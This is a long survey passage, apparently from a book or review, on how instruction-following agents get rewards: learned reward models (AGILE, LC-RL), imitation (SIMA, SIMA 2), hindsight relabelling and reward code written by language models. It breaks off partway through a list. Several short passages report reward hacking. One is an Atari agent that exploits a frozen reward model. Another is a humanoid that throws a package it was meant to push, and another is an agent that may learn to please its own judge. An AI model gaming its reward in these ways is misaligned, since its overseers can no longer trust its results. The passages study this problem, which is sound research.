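Someone who can't write a test for whether a mug is hanging from a hook can still photograph mugs hanging from hooks. With enough photographs, a network might learn to recognise when an agent has hung up a mug, and it could then supply the reward in place of a hand-written test. Two groups trained reward models for instructions in this way at about the same time. Bahdanau and colleagues used pictures of finished results, and Fu and colleagues used demonstrations of how to reach them.

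### Learning from finished results

Bahdanau and colleagues called their method AGILE, for "Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples". It starts with a dataset of instructions, each paired with a goal state. For example, one entry might pair "put a red circle above a blue square" with a picture of a grid that has a red circle directly above a blue square. The picture doesn't show how the blocks got there.

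The reward model also needs examples of failure, because otherwise it could answer "yes" to everything and always be right. AGILE takes these from the agent, which fails almost all the time at first. The two networks train together:

1. The agent receives an instruction and acts for a few steps.
2. The program stores each state the agent passes through, along with the instruction, in a buffer that holds the most recent 100,000 pairs.
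3. The reward model trains on equal numbers of pairs from the dataset, labelled as goal states, and from the buffer, labelled as failures.
4. The agent trains on the rewards that the current reward model gives it, and the cycle repeats.

The reward model outputs D(c, s), its estimate of the probability that state s is a goal state for instruction c. Training adjusts it to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(c,s)\sim\text{buffer}}\left[-\log(1 - D(c,s))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(c,g)\sim\text{dataset}}\left[-\log D(c,g)\right].$$

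The first term penalises high probabilities for the agent's states, and the second penalises low probabilities for the example goal states g. The agent's reward at step t is

$$\hat r_t = [D(c, s_t) > 0.5],$$

which is 1 if the estimated probability is above one half and 0 otherwise.

AGILE is based on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a network to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an agent's and rewards the agent for behaviour that the network classifies as the expert's. GAIL handles one task at a time, and its network compares both states and actions. AGILE's reward model also takes an instruction as input and compares only states, so it learns what the agent should achieve but not how to achieve it.

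### Why a good agent spoils its own training data

As the agent improves, more of the states in the buffer are goal states, but the program still labels them as failures. Suppose that, for one instruction, a state makes up a share p of the dataset and a share q of the buffer. The loss is lowest when

$$D(c,s) = \frac{p}{p + q}.$$

If the dataset evenly covers the 20 places where a red circle can be directly above a blue square, each place appears in 5% of the examples. Suppose the agent favors one corner, and 10% of its states show the pair there. The best value of D for that arrangement is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or one third. This is below the threshold, so the agent no longer receives a reward for a correct result.

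Bahdanau and colleagues fixed this by ranking the agent's states by D and discarding those with the highest scores, which are most likely to be real successes. The remaining share, ρ, serves as examples of failure. The best ρ was 25%, so three quarters of the agent's states were discarded. Discarding this many makes sense because an agent that finishes on step 10 of a 30-step episode and then leaves the blocks alone spends about two thirds of the episode in goal states. With larger values of ρ, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps.

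But near misses also get high scores, and discarding them removes the failures the reward model would learn most from. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore recommend tuning ρ for each task. Tuning it requires a way to measure success, and their main experiment used a programmed checker for that.

Later researchers looked for less arbitrary solutions. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) treats the agent's states as unlabelled, since some of them are successes and others are failures. If a share η of them are successes that resemble the examples, the average loss on the real failures follows from two averages that the program can measure:

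$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failures}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\ell] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}[\ell],$$

where ℓ is the penalty for calling a state a success. This avoids discarding near misses, but somebody still has to estimate η.

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much the wrong labels harm learning by training agents from demonstrations on four BabyAI tasks. The agent couldn't master any of the tasks when everything it did was labelled a failure. It needed at most a tenth as much training when the researchers used the true reward to remove successful episodes from the failures.

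Since the true reward wouldn't normally be available, they also tried swapping the instructions. An episode in which the agent goes to the yellow key is almost certainly a failure if the instruction is "put the green ball next to the red key". However, the reward model can sometimes detect a swapped instruction without using the agent's behavior, for example because the room contains no green ball. They therefore trained additional networks, including one that learned to distinguish finished demonstrations from unfinished ones. With these changes, the agents' success rates approached 100%.

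Żołna and colleagues also gave their reward model a memory so it could evaluate a whole episode. It needs that memory for instructions such as "pick up a box in front of you", because the final view doesn't show which box was in front of the agent at the start.

### How well AGILE worked

On GridLU's simpler language, with 990 instructions, the agent trained with AGILE succeeded 99.5% of the time. The best agent trained with the programmed reward succeeded 99.9% of the time, but it was also trained to predict rewards. Without that additional task, an agent with the programmed reward learned more slowly than the AGILE agent. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that the reward model's early mistakes helped. Its false positive rate was between 20% and 50% during the first 20 million steps, depending on ρ. These false positives may have given the agent easier goals at first.

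They also held out 10% of the instructions from both the agent's training and the reward model's dataset. The agent did as well on these as on the others. This is good evidence that the reward model learned the words and relations instead of memorising sentences, but it had considerable help. The instructions were formal expressions, such as

`NorthFrom(Color('red', Shape('circle', SCENE)), Color('blue', Shape('square', SCENE)))`

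and the default network had a separate module for each colour, shape and relation. The program connected these modules according to the structure of the expression, so the network never had to work out which word described which block. A more general network, which read the expression as a plain sequence of symbols, succeeded 97.5% of the time when it trained on all the instructions.

AGILE also needed a lot of examples. With 8,000 examples, the agent succeeded about 60% of the time, and it needed 130,000, or about 131 per instruction, to reach its best performance.

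GridLU's language of shapes was a more realistic test because it had no programmed reward. The reward model learned from 100,000 examples, about one in 3,900 of the possible goal states. Half of the test episodes started with four blocks of one colour. The other half also had four blocks of a second colour, and the instruction specified which colour to use.

Bahdanau and colleagues judged the final states themselves and found the correct shape in 58% of them. The agent succeeded 92% of the time with four blocks but only 24% with eight, where it usually failed because blocks of the other colour got in its way. These results come from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run was probably worse. But they chose that run using the reward model's own scores, which someone without a checker could also do.

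### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Fu and colleagues' method, language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL), learns a reward function from demonstrations instead of finished results. In their example, "go to the fruit bowl", a suitable reward function only has to detect a fruit bowl in the agent's view. The same detector works in every house, while a policy needs a different route in each one.

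Working out a reward function from someone's behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. It has no unique answer, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For instance, if every action earns zero, then anything the demonstrator does is optimal. LC-RL uses the *maximum-entropy* version, which assumes that a demonstrator is more likely to take routes with higher rewards:

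$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_t r(o_t, a_t, c)\Big).$$

Here τ is a route, oₜ is what the agent sees at step t, aₜ is its action, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A route whose total reward is one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely. A reward of zero everywhere would make all routes equally likely, so it is a poor explanation for a direct walk to the fruit bowl.

Training looks for the reward function that makes the demonstrations most likely. Each update changes the network's parameters θ in the direction

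$$\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu_{\text{demo}}(s,a) - \mu_{r}(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(o(s), a, c),$$

where μ_demo measures how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and μ_r measures how often an agent that plans optimally for the current reward would do so. If the demonstrator goes to the fruit bowl but the planner goes to the sink, the update raises the reward for the demonstrator's choices and lowers it for the planner's. Once the two behave alike, the updates stop.

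The program must therefore find the best plan again for every update. Fu and colleagues made this feasible by dividing each house into a grid and giving the planner a complete map. The reward function uses only the instruction and the agent's view and action, so it can also work in an unmapped house. They also simplified the views by replacing the colours in each image with labels for 61 kinds of object and surface.

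They trained on about 1,000 tasks, with ten demonstrations of each, and then tested several methods on new tasks in the same houses and on tasks in new houses. The table gives each method's success rate.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning (a policy that copies the best actions) | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| AGILE, with an ordinary learner | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
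| GAIL, with an exact planner | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| LC-RL, with an exact planner | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Reward model fitted to the true reward, with an exact planner | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

LC-RL did better than the other methods in new houses, but far worse than the network that learned from the true reward. Its reward function misidentified objects and often rewarded the agent for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

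The 36.4% success rate also depends on having an exact planner with a map of the new house. Fu and colleagues repeated the test with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method that works without a map, and success in new houses fell to 8.0%. It rose to 14.9% when they added rewards for progress, known as *shaping*, but they needed the map to calculate those rewards.

Some of this drop had little to do with the quality of the learned reward. Without shaping, DQN succeeded only 9.2% of the time even with the network fitted to the true reward, because it rarely reached the goal by chance. With shaping, its success rate rose to 57.5% with that network but stayed below 15% with LC-RL's reward. Fu and colleagues suggest that LC-RL's rewards contain small random variations. These don't mislead an exact planner, which finds the large reward at the goal, but they lead a learner that hasn't found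 the goal in the wrong direction.

### Do goals transfer better than actions?

Both groups argued that knowing what counts as completing an instruction should generalize to new situations better than knowing which actions complete it. Bahdanau and colleagues tested this with the immovable red squares, which had cut success on the affected instructions from 98% to 52%. They froze the reward model and let the agent practise under the new physics. Its success rate rose to 69.3% without any new examples, recovering a little over a third of the loss.

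This was easy for the reward model because a red circle above a red square looked the same as before. New houses are harder, since the reward model has to recognise a fruit bowl in an unfamiliar room. LC-RL kept about half of its original success rate there, and cloning kept about a fifth. But LC-RL had an advantage in this comparison, because its planner could use a map of each new house beforehand, while the cloned policy had to choose a route with no preparation. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may be the better choice where an agent can't practise first, for example for lack of time or for safety.

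A learned reward can also fail to train a new agent. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of clips, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. On a simulated running task, more training improved the original agent, which produced the clips, but made the new agents perform worse. The researchers think this is because a skilled agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy behaviour every new agent starts with.

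AGILE could have the same problem. Its buffer holds only the most recent 100,000 states, or about 3,300 episodes, so it loses the agent's early failures long before training ends. Bahdanau and colleagues used the frozen reward model to retrain an already skilled agent, which avoids the states where McKinney and colleagues would expect the problem to appear.

These failures aren't inevitable. Averaging five reward models prevented them in one of McKinney and colleagues' small environments. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new agents trained on corrected reward functions did nearly as well as possible in three simulated environments, although performance in one declined after much longer training.

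A reward model can also learn the wrong cue. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a network that learned to reward an agent for reaching and covering a goal block. If the environment had contained an object that destroyed the block, the network would have rewarded the agent for going to that object instead, because nothing in its training had distinguished the two events. The tests with immovable squares and new houses show that a learned reward can be worth reusing when an agent can practise again, but they can't rule out mistakes like this one in a new environment.

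### Instructions that people wrote

Fu and colleagues describe their commands as "free-form natural language", but a program generated all of them from two templates. Bahdanau and colleagues' instructions came from a formal grammar. Both groups replaced the programmed reward but kept the kind of language that programmed rewards had encouraged. Neither tested whether a reward model could learn from the varied and sometimes ambiguous sentences that people write.

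Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, pointed this out and tested versions of both methods on Room-2-Room, a collection of routes through real buildings. Each route has three instructions written by people, with an average length of 29 words. An agent succeeds if it stops within three metres of the route's end. The table gives the percentage of successes after a million training steps.

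| Method | Familiar buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| AGILE | 23.1 | 25.3 |
| LC-RL | 35.9 | 21.6 |
| Cloning | 44.5 | 30.0 |
| Zhou and Small's method | 53.0 | 35.7 |

Copying the demonstrator's actions worked better than either of the earlier reward-learning methods. The claim about transfer could still be true, because these agents had no chance to practise in the new buildings. Both methods were also at a disadvantage, since LC-RL had to run without its exact planner and AGILE trained for far fewer steps than the 500 million it received in GridLU. Still, neither method's results with generated instructions carried over to human ones. Zhou and Small's method did better partly because a second network wrote new instructions for routes the agent had taken, which gave the reward model more examples.

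The most encouraging evidence comes from Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*. They started with 3,000 recordings of a real robot arm at a desk. In many of them, the arm achieved nothing useful. Mechanical Turk workers described each recording as a command, in any words they liked. Their 6,000 descriptions included 1,699 different instructions, such as "pull the drawer out".

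The reward model compares an image from the start with a later one and estimates whether the change between them carries out the instruction. To create examples of failure, Nair and colleagues paired recordings with the wrong instructions or reversed the order of the images, so that an opening drawer appeared to close. The robot then used a second network to predict the results of possible movements and chose those with the highest predicted reward. It succeeded in 66% of trials across five tasks, compared with 36% when the reward model was trained without the reversed images.

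In a simulated version, the reward model was trained on generated instructions and tested on new wording from nine volunteers, such as "Spin nozzle left" for turning a tap. The robot succeeded 46% of the time with the new wording and 56% with the original. Without a pretrained language model to encode the sentences, these rates fell to 21% and 40%.

Nair and colleagues showed that a reward model can learn from free language without anybody programming a test for each instruction. The tasks were simple, though, and each had only ten trials. The reward model also couldn't be used for instructions such as "move in a circle slowly", because its input didn't include what happened between the two images.

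### How much work do examples save?

At ten seconds each, a person could produce AGILE's 130,000 examples in about 360 hours, or nine weeks full-time, whereas judging every episode would take at least 14,000 hours. But a competent programmer could probably write the checker for those 990 instructions in a day.

Examples are more useful when the checker is hard to write, and neither of the original experiments fully tested that case. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote a program to generate their example shapes, including every permitted rotation and reflection. Writing a program that draws every acceptable L requires most of the knowledge needed to write a checker. They suggest that people could find or label images instead. Fu and colleagues produced their demonstrations by planning with the true reward, so their method also relied on a checker, although the reward model never had access to it.

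Learning from pictures removes the need for detailed access to the environment's state, at least when the reward model is in use. It also lets people without programming skills define a task. But they still have to decide what the words in the instructions mean. If none of the examples shows two blocks touching diagonally, the reward model will probably learn that diagonal blocks aren't next to each other, whether or not anyone intended that.

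The number of examples needed also grows with the number of concepts. AGILE's reward model could handle new combinations of colours, shapes and relations because its training examples covered each of these individually. It would need new examples for "hang the mug on the hook", just as a checker would need new code. Pretrained language models reduce the number of new examples needed by connecting new words to familiar ones. *Masked IRL* (2025), a successor to LC-RL, also uses a language model to interpret ambiguous instructions and identify which details of a demonstration matter. Other researchers avoid collecting examples altogether. In *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that learned rewards often need substantial human data, and they use a pretrained model to judge the agent instead.

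### Reward modelling as an approach to alignment

Later in 2018, Bahdanau's co-author Jan Leike was lead author of a broader proposal, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). The proposal is to train agents to do what people want by learning a reward model from human feedback and then using reinforcement learning to maximise its rewards. Like AGILE, this separates what the agent should achieve from how to achieve it.

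The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. GridLU's shapes fit the second assumption well, since people can recognise an L without planning how to build one. For results that are hard to judge, such as a novel, Leike and colleagues suggest training simpler agents to help, for example by summarising the plot or checking the spelling. People would train these agents with reward models too, and could repeat the process for harder tasks.

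Leike and colleagues cite AGILE as an example of learning from goal states, and as evidence that learned rewards may generalise better than behaviour. They also suggest making reward models depend on instructions, as AGILE does, so that one model can cover many goals. An instruction would then be a label that people can read, and it could reach the agent through a separate channel that is harder to tamper with than the agent's observations.

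They expect several difficulties that had already appeared on a small scale in these experiments. One is the amount of feedback required, since AGILE used more than 100,000 examples for a five-by-five grid. Another is that an agent may fail to learn the behavior its reward model rewards, as happened when Fu and colleagues replaced their planner with DQN.

Leike and colleagues also warn that agents can learn to exploit a frozen reward model. In one Atari game, the reward model gave an agent rising scores while its real score collapsed. They recommend collecting feedback throughout training so that people can notice and correct such mistakes. AGILE does part of this automatically, because it keeps giving the reward model the agent's latest states as examples of failure. But it discards high-scoring states from those examples, which can include states the reward model wrongly accepts, and no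 person looks at these discarded states during training.

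## Can imitation or relabelling replace a reward for each instruction?

A reward model still has to score each of the agent's attempts against the instruction given. Two other approaches start with behaviour and find an instruction that fits it. In imitation, people carry out tasks and the agent learns to copy them. In hindsight relabelling, the agent acts and a person or program then describes what it achieved, even if it was instructed to do something else.

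### Copying people

The simplest kind of imitation, behavioural cloning, needs recordings of people acting and an instruction that fits each recording. Suppose a recording shows someone playing a space game, and the instruction is "collect carbon". At each step t, the network receives the image oₜ and the instruction c, and gives a probability to every action the player could have taken. Training raises the probability of aₜ, the action the player did take, by minimising

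$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,\tau)\sim \text{dataset}}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, c)\right],$$

where τ is the recording. If the network gave the player's key press a probability of 0.1, that step adds 2.3 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds only 0.1. The formula contains no reward, so nobody has to write a test for collecting carbon.

Cloning worked badly in Fu and colleagues' new houses, but their commands came from only two templates. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger test of cloning by Google DeepMind, with an agent called SIMA. The test used more than ten 3D environments, some built for research and others commercial games, such as the planet-exploration game *No Man's Sky* and the Norse-themed survival game *Valheim*. SIMA sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a human player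 would.

Reinforcement learning would have been difficult in these games because they provide no signal of whether a player has carried out an arbitrary instruction. Each copy of a game also needs its own graphics processor, so the researchers couldn't run hundreds or thousands of copies at once.

They gathered language in two ways. Some people played freely, and annotators added instructions to the recordings afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving each instruction before the other acted on it. Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025), in *SIMA 2*, a paper on the agent's successor, point out that an instruction written afterwards may not match what the player was trying to do.

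Most of SIMA's training used instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out. When the agent plays, it scores the possible actions with and without the instruction, then exaggerates the difference, which makes it less likely to do whatever players usually do in that situation. Training on many games also helped. On average, SIMA did 67% better than agents trained on a single environment.

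### Who decides whether the agent succeeded?

The training loss doesn't show whether an agent trained by imitation can carry out instructions. Abi Raad and colleagues found that, beyond the most basic skills, how well an agent predicted people's actions in new recordings was at most weakly related to its success. An agent can succeed by taking a different route from the player, or fail because it copied nearly every action but missed the one that mattered.

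They therefore needed other ways to check for success. In the research worlds, programs read the true state of the environment, for instance to test whether the agent had lifted a green cube. In *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*, programs could often read the on-screen messages that appear when a player collects something. But no game has a message for "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot". For tasks that programs couldn't check, people with at least 16 hours' experience of the game rated videos of the agent, usually with five raters per video.

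On one set of tasks in *No Man's Sky*, SIMA succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 11% for an agent that received no instructions and 60% for experienced human players. The human score was this low partly because the judges failed anyone who did something irrelevant before completing the task. Some players seem to have failed "recharge the mining beam" because they opened the starship menu first.

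The full test set had 1,485 tasks. If five people had each rated one attempt at every task for each of three training runs, the total would have been about 22,000 ratings, far fewer than the millions of episodes in a single GridLU training run. Imitation reduces the checking to an amount people can manage, though it doesn't remove the need for it.

### SIMA 2 and the return of the checker

The first SIMA learned language from scratch, so its vocabulary was limited to the words in its annotations. SIMA 2 starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a smaller version of Google's Gemini model for text and images. Bolton and colleagues trained it on recorded gameplay mixed with some of Gemini's ordinary training data. For a small number of recordings, a larger Gemini model also generated reasoning and dialogue to accompany the player's actions. SIMA 2 could follow "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato"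 as well as instructions in French, although its gameplay data was in English.

After imitation, the researchers trained the agent further with reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a starting point in a game, an instruction and a checker to detect completion. People suggested many of the tasks after exploring the games. The researchers also ran their checkers on recordings of human players to find completed tasks, which they turned into new training tasks. To evaluate the agent in commercial games, they wrote programs that looked for text, colours or particular key presses, a process they describe as manual. Imitation had given the agent a wide range of skills, but improving it by trial and error still required tests for particular outcomes.

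SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA in the games it had trained on, and came close to human performance. It also completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories in Minecraft, which was not in its training data, while SIMA managed only two. Without the gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%.

Bolton and colleagues then let the agent practise in *ASKA*, a Viking game it had never trained on, without human demonstrations or hand-written rewards. One Gemini model proposed tasks, and another watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. In a version of the experiment with a fixed set of tasks, the agent at first passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it passed them all and scored higher on average than experienced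 players.

The same model scored the agent during training and in the final evaluation, so the agent may partly have learned to do whatever that model scores highly. A separate test gives better evidence that the agent improved. When people guided the agent through the game with instructions, the version that had practised got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

### Turning a failure into a success

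Hindsight relabelling began with goals that were easy to write as numbers. If a robot is supposed to push a block to one position but pushes it to another, the attempt is still an example of how to reach the second position. The method in *Hindsight Experience Replay* stores the attempt again with the second position as its goal. When the goal is an instruction, someone has to describe the result in words before the attempt can be relabelled.

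In *ACTRCE*, a "teacher" describes what the agent did as an instruction. Suppose an agent in the Doom environment is told "Go to the armor" but walks to a blue torch, so it gets no reward. The teacher describes the result as "Go to the blue torch", and the program stores a copy of the episode with this instruction and a final reward of 1. It also stores a copy with an instruction for an object the agent didn't reach, such as "Go to the red pillar", and a reward of 0.

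The agent can learn from these copies because its actions would have had the same effects under any instruction. It learns an estimate Q(s, a, c) of the return from taking action a in state s under instruction c. For the new instruction c′, training moves this estimate towards

$$r(c', s_{t+1}) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a', c').$$

At the last step the target is 1, because the agent has reached the torch. If γ is 0.99, the target for the step before eventually becomes 0.99, and so on back to the start. The original instruction doesn't appear in the calculation.

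In a room with seven objects, the agent succeeded 80% of the time with a teacher and 8% without one. In an easier room with five objects, where the instructions named two objects to visit, it succeeded 97% of the time with a teacher and 11.5% without one. It learned about as well when the teacher gave advice only during the first 1% of training.

Descriptions of undesirable results also helped. In a grid world with six lava tiles, the agent had to reach goals of particular colours. It succeeded about 80% of the time when the teacher also described its walks into lava, with phrases such as "Reach red lava", and 63% of the time when the teacher described only desirable results. Walking to a lava tile takes the same skills as walking to a goal.

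### What does the describer need to know?

A checker has to handle whatever instruction the agent received, but a describer only has to find an instruction that the state satisfies, so it can avoid hard cases. If it isn't clear whether a chair is near the window, the describer can output "put the chair beside the bookcase" instead, or output nothing.

However, the agent learns only from the words the describer uses. If the describer never uses "near" or "tidy", relabelling will never teach the agent what they mean. The descriptions also have to resemble instructions people might give. "Stay in the room" fits almost every episode, but an agent would learn little from it.

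*ACTRCE*'s teacher is a program that reads the simulator's state and chooses a training instruction that fits the object the agent reached. It must therefore encode which descriptions fit which objects, just as a checker does. A person could describe the results instead, without writing any code.

*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to write the descriptions. The network learned to produce the instruction from the final state of each successful attempt. After 1,000 successes, it began to describe the agent's failures. Fewer than a fifth of its descriptions were completely right at first, but this eventually rose to 78%. The agent did nearly as well as one with a perfect describer, while an agent without relabelling reached a success rate of about 10%.

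The descriptions don't have to be very accurate. In a separate test, Cideron and colleagues gave each attribute in a description, such as colour or size, a 50% chance of being wrong. The agent still performed 80% as well as one that received perfect descriptions. However, their method needs the original reward to identify the successes it uses to train the describer.

Descriptions can also connect words to skills the agent already has. *Language-Conditioned Goal Generation* (Colas, Akakzia and colleagues, 2020) started with a simulated robot arm that had learned to arrange three blocks without language. After each attempt, a "social partner" described one change, for example "get red above green". From these descriptions, a network learned to translate 102 instructions into arrangements the arm could make. The robot succeeded on its first try 89% of the time, but it relied on built-in tests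 for "close" and "above".

### Relabelling a language model's answers

*Replay Failures as Successes* applies the idea to language models, in a method called Hindsight instruction Replay. Suppose a prompt asks for a two-paragraph critique in capital letters, with a label on each paragraph. The model writes two labelled paragraphs but in lowercase, so it gets no reward. The program removes the requirement for capitals from the prompt and stores the same answer with a reward of 1. The answer now has a different reward under each of two prompts that differ only in the requirement the model missed.

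The model writes six answers to each prompt, and the program normally chooses two failures to replay. It ranks them by

$$F(y) = F_{\text{div}}(y) + \lambda F_{\text{int}}(y),$$

where F_div measures how uncertain the model was about its choice of words in answer y, and F_int is the share of requirements the answer met. The weight λ grows during training, so the program favours variety at first and nearly correct answers later.

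The table gives the percentage of prompts in IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, for which each model met every requirement. The second column shows results for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is the share of requirements met.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Replay of random failures | Replay of selected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.8 | 26.6 | 28.2 | 30.4 |
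| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.2 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

Roughly half of the improvement over ordinary training came from replaying failures, and the rest came from choosing well which failures to replay. But the program has to check every requirement to determine which ones to remove. It uses hand-written rules to check requirements such as length and format, and another language model to check those such as style. The method gets more training out of these checks but doesn't replace any of them.

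### Relabelling a robot's failures

The most direct test of relabelling without a hand-written describer comes from Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a pretrained network that takes images and an instruction and controls a robot. The usual training method in their experiments, GRPO, compares a group of attempts at the same instruction. Attempt i, with reward Rᵢ, gets the score

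$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}},$$

with a small constant added below the line to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes the actions in attempts with positive scores more likely. If all eight attempts at "put the green container in the bowl" fail, they all score 0 and the robot learns nothing.

Xu and colleagues' system gives a vision-language model the video of one failed attempt and a list of the objects in the scene. The model describes what the robot did, for example "put the tape in the bowl", or outputs "Nothing" if the robot didn't touch anything. The model then rates all eight attempts against the new instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if the result is unclear. If two attempts put the tape in the bowl and the other six clearly failed, the two successes now score about 1.7 and the others about −0.6.

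So this describer also has to judge, but only for an instruction it has just written about something it saw. The researchers still had to define some words. They specified in the prompt that "in" a container means inside it, not resting on top.

In simulation, the method matched GRPO's best performance using about a fifth as many attempts. One task, "close the microwave", started with a success rate of zero and stayed there under GRPO. With relabelling, the robot learned from descriptions such as "Pull the microwave door open" and eventually succeeded 94% of the time. When the researchers kept the rewards but shuffled the descriptions among groups of attempts, success fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the robot learned from the match between words and actions.

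They also trained a real robot arm, which had already been trained on 20 demonstrations of each of nine tasks. Before this further training, it had never put the green container in the bowl, and it often grabbed the tape whatever the instruction was. After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56% of the time with relabelling and 22% with GRPO alone. Each method had only one training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In both cases, a person judged whether the robot had carried out the original instruction.

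The vision-language model sometimes described things that hadn't happened. For one video of a robot handling a wine bottle, it produced the instruction "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl". Letting the model answer "Nothing" or "unsure" reduced such errors, and the robot learned more slowly when Xu and colleagues removed either option.

### Skills that never appear

Imitation can teach an agent only what people have recorded, or combinations and variations of it. If no player ever hangs a mug on a hook, no recording shows the necessary movements. The low scores of the untrained Gemini models suggest that an agent can't work out those movements from knowledge of language alone.

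Relabelling can use behaviour that nobody demonstrated, but the agent has to produce it first. The real robot had already practised moving the container and the bowl in other tasks, so it needed to combine familiar skills. If a robot never brings a mug near a hook, relabelling can't provide examples of hanging it up. Xu and colleagues found that adding some randomness to the robot's movements produced more useful failures, but too much made its behaviour incoherent.

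A short description also leaves out much of what happened. If the robot knocks over a vase on its way to the bowl, the attempt can still be relabelled "put the tape in the bowl" and counted as a success. Recordings of people have an advantage here because most people try not to break things, even when nobody tells them to be careful.

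## Can a pretrained model write the reward or judge the result?

If a robot has never hung up a mug and has no recordings of anyone doing it, it has to practise, which requires a reward. Pretrained models already contain a lot of information about mugs and hooks. A language model might be able to write the checker that a programmer would otherwise write, or a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, might be able to judge from images of each attempt whether the mug is on the hook.

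### Choosing numbers for a hand-written reward

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used GPT-4 to turn instructions into rewards for a simulated robot dog and a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. All the rewards had the form

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big).$$

Each term rᵢ measures the gap between some quantity, such as the height of the robot's body, and a target ψᵢ. The function nᵢ turns the gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero, and the weight wᵢ determines how much the penalty matters. Yu and colleagues wrote the terms, and GPT-4 chose the targets and weights.

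For the instruction "Make robot dog stand up on two feet", GPT-4 first filled in a form with blanks for details such as the angle of the torso and the height of each foot. A second prompt then turned the completed form into code:

```python
set_torso_rewards(height=0.7, pitch=np.deg2rad(90))
set_feet_pos_rewards('back_left', height=0.0)
set_feet_pos_rewards('front_left', height=0.7)
```

The full version has matching lines for the right feet. The reward is highest when the torso is upright, the back feet are on the ground and the front feet are 70 centimetres up. A planner with a simulation of the robot's physics then searched for movements that would earn a high reward and updated its plan at every step. The robot could therefore attempt a new instruction without training.

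GPT-4 could also use knowledge that nobody had put in the form. One instruction was to head towards the sun early in the morning, which meant the robot had to face east. The system could handle about 90% of the 17 test tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the language model could only combine ready-made skills. In ten attempts at each task, a real robot arm picked up an apple seven times, picked up a cube seven times and opened a drawer eight times.

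However, the form is another template, with slots for numbers instead of nouns, and Yu and colleagues had to design a new form for each type of robot. GPT-4 could reward only what the existing terms measured and couldn't write a reward that changed partway through a task.

### Writing the whole reward

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) dropped the fixed list of terms. An expert describes the environment as a set of Python classes. For example, a chair has a position and a function that returns points on its surface, and a robot has coordinates for its fingers. GPT-4 can then write any reward code using these classes. For "push the chair to the marked position", the code can penalise the distance between the robot's hand and the chair, then add points for reaching each stage of the task. About 10% of the programs failed to run at first, but giving the model the error messages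 reduced this to almost zero.

In 13 of 17 simulated tasks with robot arms, agents trained on the generated rewards did about as well as, or better than, agents trained on expert-tuned rewards. The method also taught simulated robots six movements that had no expert reward, including a back flip. People who watched videos of the attempts judged at least 94% of them successful for each movement.

Users could correct the reward after seeing the result. A four-legged robot called Ant was told to lie down and ended up on its back. A user explained which way up it should be, and GPT-4 rewrote the reward. This is one way to deal with ambiguous instructions, but the user only discovers the ambiguity after a full round of training.

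Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, automated this trial and error. A language model writes several rewards, the program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one using statistics such as how much each part of the reward contributed. The model never sees what the agent did. Two agents can earn similar totals while behaving very differently, so the statistics may not show that something has gone wrong. In one later test, a simulated humanoid trained with a Eureka reward was supposed to push a package to a target but threw it there.

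### Watching the robot before revising the code

That test comes from Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, RDA, adds a visual check to Eureka's loop:

1. GPT-5 reads the instruction and a description of the environment, and splits the task into roughly five to ten subtasks.
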